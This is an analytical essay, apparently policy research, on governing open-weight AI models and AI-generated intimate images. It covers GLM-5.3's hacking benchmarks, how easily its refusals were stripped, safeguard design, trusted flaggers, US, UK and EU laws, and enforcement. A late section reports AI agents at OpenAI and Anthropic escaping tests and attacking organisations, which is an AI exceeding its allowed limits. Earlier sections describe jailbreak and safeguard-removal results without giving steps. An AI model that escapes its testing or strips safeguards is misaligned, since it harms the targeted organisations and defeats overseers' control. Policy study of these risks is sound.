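A developer that runs a model on its own servers can correct many of its mistakes. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the developer can detect misuse, improve safeguards as people find weaknesses in them, control who has access, and withdraw the model. The report notes that a developer permanently loses these options by releasing the weights.

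People can also do harm with an open-weight model without meaning to. *Beyond the Binary* cites research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards by training it further for a harmless purpose. Standard tests often miss the change, and the threat of punishment does little to prevent a mistake that people do not know they are making.

In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, Hu and Rong (2026) distinguish two reasons why rules can fail to control an AI system. In an accountability gap, nobody can find a person who is responsible for the system. In an incapacitation gap, the authorities can find the responsible person, but punishing that person does not stop the system.

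Hu and Rong's example of an incapacitation gap is Tornado Cash, a service that hides who sent cryptocurrency to whom by pooling and redistributing users' money. It runs as a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain, a public record kept by thousands of computers, and nobody can alter those programs. In 2024 a court sentenced one of its founders, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering, but Hu and Rong write that this had no effect on the programs, which kept processing transactions.

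However, they also cite research showing that sanctions sharply reduced the amount of money passing through Tornado Cash, because intermediaries complied. The sanctions had this effect even though nobody could switch the service off. Pressure on intermediaries might similarly reduce the use of a dangerous open-weight model, especially one that is too large to run on a home computer.

### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

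The Chinese company Z.ai launched such a model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August 2026 and released its weights about two weeks later. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published on 29 September, reports Anthropic's tests comparing it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected defenders five months earlier because of its hacking ability.

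ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into a working attack, or exploit. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). Chance could easily explain a difference that small. On a second set of 100 tasks involving other open-source software, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%. Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, had failed at all 100.

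A researcher also set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several previously unknown flaws and built a web page that could use them together to read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer.

Fasano and colleagues then tested the model's safeguards in simulated attacks, running 50 trials of each of three methods for bypassing them. GLM-5.3 complied in 64% of trials with the least effective method, and in all 50 trials after Anthropic had removed the safeguards from the weights. Vonk reports that the altered model refused 2% to 12% of a separate set of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90% before the alteration. The alteration cost about $4,400 in computing and did not reduce the model's scores on science questions.

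None of the three approaches worked on Anthropic's protected models, but two of them require access that Anthropic does not give its customers. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of keeping weights private more than it shows that Anthropic is better at training models to refuse. Vonk also points out that Anthropic profits from selling closed models and that GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. That is a reason to check Anthropic's conclusions against other people's tests.

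Twelve days earlier, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had published its own assessment, calling GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" but judging it about four months behind the best American models. CAISI gave it 61.1% on ExploitBench, compared with 100% for the best American model. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai's own figures were 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Anthropic's later Mythos 5.

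Anthropic's 12% is the share of single attempts that produced a complete exploit, whereas CAISI's 61.1% is higher because CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave credit for partial success. An attacker who can keep trying does not need a high success rate. Ten independent attempts at 12% each would have a 72% chance of producing at least one exploit. The real chance for a typical flaw is probably lower, because the model is likely to succeed repeatedly on easy flaws and never on hard ones.

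GLM-5.3 is too large for a laptop and needs data-centre hardware. Most criminals would have to rent that hardware, so cloud companies have some opportunity to refuse them. But a cloud company usually cannot tell from a rented machine's workload whether the customer is attacking a browser or defending one.

### How much do open weights add to the danger?

A dangerous ability in a new model matters less if attackers already had other ways to do the same thing. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that researchers should measure "marginal risk", the risk that open models add beyond that of closed models and older tools such as search engines. They examined research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found too little evidence to say how much risk open weights added.

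By 2026 there was much better evidence on AI models' hacking ability. In July, CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of its choosing, on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks. Within weeks anyone could download GLM-5.3, which could build complete exploits. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

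GLM-5.3 helps a criminal with some money and little expertise much more than it helps a state's hackers, who can already write exploits and may have better tools of their own. The criminal gains more because closed models with similar abilities either refuse to help or are open only to vetted organisations. Some criminals are evidently interested. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) cites a security consultant who said hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get round GLM-5.2's limits.

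These results substantially weaken the case that open models add little to attackers' abilities, at least in hacking. They don't cover biological weapons, and they don't show how many attacks have happened because of open models or how many would have happened anyway. Many of the flaws in the tests already had fixes, so the exploits would work mainly on computers whose owners had not installed the fixes, though there can be millions of those, as the Conficker worm showed.

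Comparing each model only with what is already available can also hide a large cumulative change. If ten successive releases each made attackers 10% more effective than the one before, every developer could truthfully call its own contribution modest, but attackers would end up about 2.6 times as effective.

### Do defenders need open models?

Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws first. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 alongside OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code for weaknesses. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) suggests that GLM-5.3 could be "a gift" to companies that want a cheaper way to check their systems. Defenders can also run an open model without sending confidential code to another company, and its developer cannot withdraw it or suddenly change its behaviour. In July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack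 on its systems because leading closed models would not.

Safety researchers need open models too, since AISI says some of its own work requires access to weights. In *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, says the clearest argument for openness is that it prevents power from concentrating in a few companies.

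Restricted access can also help defenders. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. But Anthropic chose the partners, so a volunteer maintaining a small but widely used program might never receive an invitation.

Attackers benefit more than defenders from equal access to AI models, because a defender who finds a flaw has to write a fix, publish it and wait for everyone else to install it, while an attacker needs only one computer that still has the flaw. Some maintainers, such as curl's, were already struggling to keep up with accurate reports of flaws. Open models are therefore most useful to defenders who can repair software quickly, and a period of restricted access gives slower defenders time to catch up.

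### Testing a model before its release

Developers can no longer correct an open-weight model once it is released, so the best time to find its dangers is before release. OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025 for extra tests, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel. OpenAI trained copies of the model to perform malicious tasks, to learn what an attacker could make it do. This is a much better test than asking the finished model harmful questions, because anyone can remove an open-weight model's refusals. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models and released it.

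Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI set its own standard without outside oversight and compared gpt-oss with a baseline that keeps changing. The method also tests only the attacks that the developer thinks of and has the resources to try. A finding of low risk may not last if somebody later discovers a better way to train the model or gives it new tools.

Developers can also widen access in stages. For about two weeks after GLM-5.3 launched, only selected security partners could use it, and only in controlled environments. In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said they knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying the release of weights.

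Z.ai said it had also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring protect only Z.ai's own service, so downloaded copies of the model have only the training. Vonk reports that modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of the release. The two-week delay also gave most software maintainers little time to prepare, since security researchers commonly allow 90 days to repair a single flaw.

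Özcan and colleagues would like stricter conditions for more capable models, with the most sensitive weights available only to verified users for approved purposes. This could work for a small group with something to lose, such as national laboratories, but it would be fragile with thousands of users, as the leak of Meta's LLaMA showed.

### Safeguards that survive modification

If safeguards could survive attempts to remove them, developers could release model weights more safely without restricting who gets them. Researchers have tried training models to resist later changes and to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Özcan and colleagues report criticism that these techniques either damage useful abilities or are too easy to defeat, but think it is too early to give up on them.

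Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may work better, because the model then has little to recover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering out text related to biological threats. Their models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood, and their unrelated abilities did not decline. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so an attacker with the right documents could replace what had been filtered out.

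Filtering is much less promising against hacking. Repairing browser flaws takes largely the same knowledge as exploiting them, so a model without that knowledge would be poor at programming. Hu and Rong cite a 2026 review in which Casper and colleagues describe 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. The reviewers conclude that no standard tool for closed models, such as filters or central monitoring, is reliable for models that people can alter and run unobserved.

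### When a rival releases anyway

Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests. Both companies may have tested privately and found their models safe, but outsiders could not check. Meta also released its then most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment of them against its own safety framework. *Beyond the Binary* describes the wider problem that one company can judge a model too dangerous to release while another freely publishes its equivalent.

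A company has less incentive to hold back a model if a rival will soon release an equivalent one. Suppose a release would lead to 100 extra attacks a month, and a rival will publish an equivalent model in three months. Waiting prevents at most 300 attacks, compared with 1,200 a year if there were no rival. After that, the attacks happen anyway and the rival has the users, so the cautious company's staff and investors will reasonably ask what the sacrifice achieved.

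The problem grows with the number of developers. If ten companies can each build a dangerous model, and each independently has a 90% chance of withholding it, the chance that all ten do so is about 35%. The least cautious company effectively decides for everyone, and it may have misjudged the danger without being reckless.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) observed in August that Chinese laboratories were pressing ahead while some American ones slowed their releases over security risks. Z.ai's two-week delay is a small counterexample, and even temporary restraint can be valuable if people use the time. GLM-5.3 trailed the best American models by roughly four months, which gave defenders time to find and repair flaws. When a developer publishes its tests, customers and governments can also more easily ask its rivals for theirs. But there is no shared standard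 for which results should stop a release, so critics cannot easily show that a rival broke one.

### Building the rules into the technology

Hu and Rong propose that where nobody can find or control the people behind an AI system, the technology it relies on should make forbidden actions fail. They compare this to a barrier in the middle of a road, which works whether or not the driver knows the traffic laws. Their proposal concerns AI agents that run on decentralised networks, especially those that hold their own cryptocurrency and pay for their own computing.

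Two draft standards for Ethereum illustrate how such a protocol could work. Under ERC-8004, agents join public registries that record their identity, their reputation and checks on their work. Other participants cannot discover an agent that has not registered. Under ERC-8183, a program holds the customer's payment and releases it only when an evaluator confirms that the agent did the job. The program can also block funding for a job if the agent's reputation is too low. None of this requires anyone to identify the agent's owner.

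These protocols could reduce fraud between agents that trade with one another, provided that owners cannot fill the registries with false identities and friendly evaluators. They would not deter someone who runs GLM-5.3 on a rented machine or makes fake nudes at home, because neither activity requires the registries or the payment system. Hu and Rong acknowledge that the standards govern only agents that use them and that agents may exit to more permissive networks.

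They set four conditions that protocols must meet to be more than effective:

- Legitimacy requires that the people who write the rules have proper authority to do so.
- Contestability requires a way for people to challenge and change the rules.
- Transparency requires an explanation of the protocol's values and trade-offs that people can read, as well as its code.
- Non-domination requires that no group can use control of the protocol to exercise arbitrary power over others.

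These conditions are sensible, but satisfying one can make another harder to meet. A program that nobody can alter is safe from a corrupt administrator, but nobody can correct an unjust rule in it either. An upgrade procedure solves that problem but gives power to whoever controls the upgrades. Some projects let holders of a digital token vote, which favours the rich, attracts few voters and excludes people who own no tokens. A woman harassed by an AI agent would probably have no vote on the rules that let it operate.

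Hu and Rong accept that no existing proposal meets all four conditions, and that protocols depend on institutions to get constraints built in, for example by setting standards or certifying hardware. A government that wanted such constraints could at least approach chip makers and the maintainers of major networks, who are much easier to find than an anonymous agent's owner.

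## Does informal enforcement work better with law behind it?

Governments can change how companies police themselves just by making a law look likely. Political scientists call this the "shadow of hierarchy", where "hierarchy" means a government's power to give orders. Héritier and Eckert's *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* found that, for environmental agreements in two European industries, the threat of legislation made companies willing to regulate themselves. Once the agreements had prevented legislation, the threat became much weaker, and each industry's performance depended on its market incentives.

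Suppose a law would cost an AI company £10 million a year and voluntary safeguards would cost £2 million. The safeguards are worth paying for if they reduce the chance of the law by more than 20 percentage points. If ministers drop the bill, the company can save £2 million by letting the safeguards lapse, unless it expects ministers to notice. It can also rely on its rivals' safeguards, since preventing the law would spare every company.

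Two AI cases loosely fit this account. xAI restricted Grok three days after Ofcom's letter, and Civitai banned models of real people just after Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. But both companies were also under other pressure, and the relevant laws already existed, so neither case isolates the effect of a threat.

The opposing view is that law can weaken informal enforcement. People may stop doing something voluntarily once it becomes somebody's legal duty, and volunteers who run a forum may close it because they fear a fine.

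### Trusted flaggers

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a national regulator can accredit an organisation as a trusted flagger if the organisation has expertise in a particular kind of illegal content, is independent of the platforms and reports accurately. Platforms must then give its reports priority and decide on them without undue delay, as Radel-Cormann (2026) explains in *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines*. The regulator can withdraw the status if the organisation reports carelessly. Trusted flaggers cannot order removals, because platforms must still check whether reported content is illegal, as Agence Europe notes. It reports that there were more than 70 trusted flaggers by May 2026.

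For *There is literally zero funding*, Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026) interviewed representatives of seven trusted flaggers. One organisation spent six to seven months and more than 200 hours getting accredited. The status brought no extra money, and staff fitted the work around their other duties. One platform sent a link that worked for an hour and accepted at most ten web addresses. Meta accepted 20 per report, so an organisation that found 300 copies of a fake nude would have to file 15 reports.

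One interviewee recalled that they used to email Meta and get a reaction. This is modest evidence that law can make informal enforcement less effective, because a formal procedure had replaced an informal channel that worked better for that organisation. But Sekwenz and her colleagues interviewed no platforms or regulators, and many of the flaggers were new to the role.

e-Enfance (2026), a French child protection charity with trusted flagger status, says that more than half of the content it reported on Snapchat, YouTube and Facebook stayed online. On X, nearly three-quarters did. Some of it may have been legal, and only a comparison with ordinary users' reports could show whether accreditation helps.

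One of the interviewees pointed out that the scheme does not cover smaller platforms. The priority channel is therefore missing from many of the small, often offshore sites where Shultz and colleagues think most deepfake abuse happens.

### The 48-hour rule

In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act lets people whose intimate images are posted without consent request removal themselves. A platform that receives a valid request must remove the image and any duplicates within 48 hours or risk a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, according to *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, began enforcing this duty on 19 May 2026. The FTC (2026) also opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore requests or provide no way to make them.

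If the fediverse server Birch were in the United States, Maya could ask its operators to delete the fake nudes and complain to the FTC if they hadn't done so within two days. That could remove the pictures at their source, which defederation cannot do. She would still have to send a separate request to every other server that had a copy.

In its first enforcement step, the FTC sent warning letters to only 12 companies that offer undressing tools, because they appeared to give people no way to request removal. The FTC states in the letter that it is not a formal finding of a violation. A company could probably answer this complaint by adding a request form while still offering its undressing tool. The letters also don't include data on how many pictures other platforms removed in time.

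A platform risks a penalty if it leaves up an image it should have removed, but the Act protects it if it removes a lawful one in good faith. A hurried moderator therefore has good reason to delete images without looking closely. People could exploit this to get rid of pictures they merely dislike.

### Small forums and the Online Safety Act

A company whose moderators work in shifts can easily meet a 48-hour deadline, but a volunteer who is away for the weekend may miss it. The UK's Online Safety Act places a different burden on small operators by requiring them to assess in writing the risk of illegal content on their service. The maximum fine is £18 million even for a forum with no revenue. A one in 10,000 chance of that fine is an expected loss of £1,800, which is more than many hobbyists would spend on a forum in a year.

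Some operators decided to close their sites or block UK visitors rather than take the risk. In December 2024 Dee Kitchen, who ran the London cycling forum LFGSS and hosted about 300 other small communities, announced that they would all close in March 2025, the day before the Act's first duties took effect. Other volunteers later took over LFGSS and kept it online. Civitai, which has a small staff for a site of its size, blocked visitors from the UK in July 2025 and blamed the burden of complying with the Act.

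These cases show that legal duties can drive out small operators, but not how often. Nobody appears to have published a reliable count of the forums or fediverse servers that closed or blocked UK users, and hobby forums were losing members to larger sites long before the Act. The fear of fines was probably exaggerated, since Ofcom has concentrated on small services it considers risky, such as 4chan. But even when a forum closes out of exaggerated fear, its members may lose moderators who knew them if they move to a large platform.

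Civitai's block is harder to judge. It made deepfake models a little less convenient for people in Britain to get, which some victims might welcome, but it did not remove any models from the site.

### What the EU ban covers

The EU's ban on AI undressing systems took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act to prohibit anyone from placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

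A provider, meaning whoever develops a system and releases it under their own name, breaks the ban if the system is intended to make such material. A provider also breaks it if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from the system without significant technical changes, and the provider has not added reasonable and adequate safeguards. A user breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

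| Who | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| A company selling an undressing app | Yes, because that is the app's purpose |
| A company running a general image generator | Yes, if undressing is foreseeable and repeatable and the safeguards are inadequate |
| A developer releasing a complete open-source image system | Yes, on the same tests, though what it must do about later misuse depends partly on how it released the system |
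| A developer publishing only model weights | Unclear, because the AI Act treats a model as one component of a system |
| A host storing other people's models | Probably not for storage alone, but the Digital Services Act has separate rules on illegal content |
| Someone making a fake nude privately at home | Probably not, because the AI Act excludes personal, non-professional use, though criminal law may apply |

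Before the ban took effect, The Next Web objected that such laws target apps and leave the models on Hugging Face untouched. The final text goes further. Most of the image-editing models in AI Forensics' tests undressed a person when asked, which closely matches the test of a foreseeable and repeatable result. The objection is still strong for bare weights and for hosts. In July the Commission said it was examining AI Forensics' findings and pointed to both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*). Guidelines on the ban may settle some of these questions, but they were only a draft in early December. The consultation on them runs until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll, 2026, *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*).

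The ban would also not apply to much of what Grok produced in January. It covers images of exposed genitals, buttocks and female breasts, but not partly nude pictures in which intimate parts are hidden, such as a typical picture of a stranger in a bikini. Other laws, such as those on privacy, may still apply.

The AI Act also covers foreign providers that sell in the EU and foreign systems whose output people use there, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. That gives European authorities jurisdiction over an offshore undressing site, but they may have as much trouble collecting a fine from it as Ofcom has had with 4chan.

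### How quickly the Commission has acted

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. Its first big case concerns the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and a similar escape at Anthropic, whose Claude model attacked three organisations during testing (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 14 October 2026).

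The Commission sent both companies requests for information that month. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in early December the Commission was still assessing the replies but could open formal investigations in December or January. By then, more than 19 weeks had passed since OpenAI first publicly admitted its role. Hugging Face had contained the attack and warned its users within days.

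The comparison is a little unfair, because the Commission did not yet have these powers when the agents broke in, and deciding whether a company broke the law takes longer than replacing stolen passwords. But the case may also fail because the AI Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied. A possible answer, which Stanciuc mentions, is that the companies failed to properly assess the risks of their internal research.

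The new rules are unlikely to make enforcement much faster. Grok's peak in output lasted nine days, but if a national authority asks the AI Office to act against a system that only the Office supervises, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

### Dividing the work

These laws divide the work differently. Regulators accredit trusted flaggers, who find illegal posts, and platforms decide what to remove. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the victim finds the image, the platform has to remove it, and the FTC pursues platforms that refuse. The EU ban requires providers to prevent the images, so it depends least on victims and volunteers, but authorities have to judge whether a provider's safeguards were good enough.

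Communities are usually better placed to detect and contain harm because they are already present. A host can hide a model within an hour of a report, and a fediverse moderator can quickly block a server. Communities can also act on conduct that is legal but unwelcome, such as posting bikini edits of strangers.

Public bodies have advantages at later stages. Hadfield and Weingast thought collective punishment needs a common definition of a wrong, and a statute can supply one. The EU's list of intimate parts, for example, would settle whether swimwear counts, at least for enforcing the ban. Communities could still adopt stricter rules.

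Public bodies can also compel evidence. METR could investigate OpenAI's agents only with the company's permission. The AI Office can demand documents and inspect premises, and it can charge a company under its supervision up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply. The company can appeal a penalty to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. The developers whose games itch.io hid had no equivalent right of appeal.

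Repeat offenders most need attention from public authorities. A prolific uploader of deepfake models can return after a ban under a new name. If making or sharing the models is illegal, police who identify the uploader could track them across accounts.

Communities could sensibly act first, with measures they can reverse, and leave permanent penalties to authorities that hear both sides. A host could, for example, hide a reported model immediately, keep a copy as evidence and restore the model if a reviewer found nothing wrong.

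This arrangement would mean more work for the people who collect the evidence. One of Sekwenz and colleagues' interviewees said that platforms' lawyers try to discredit a flagger's evidence in court, and described their organisation as "making ourselves vulnerable, working for free". Public money would help, but an organisation that depends on government funding may find it harder to show that it is not choosing targets for the government. Legal scholars already worry that officials could use trusted flagging to censor speech indirectly.
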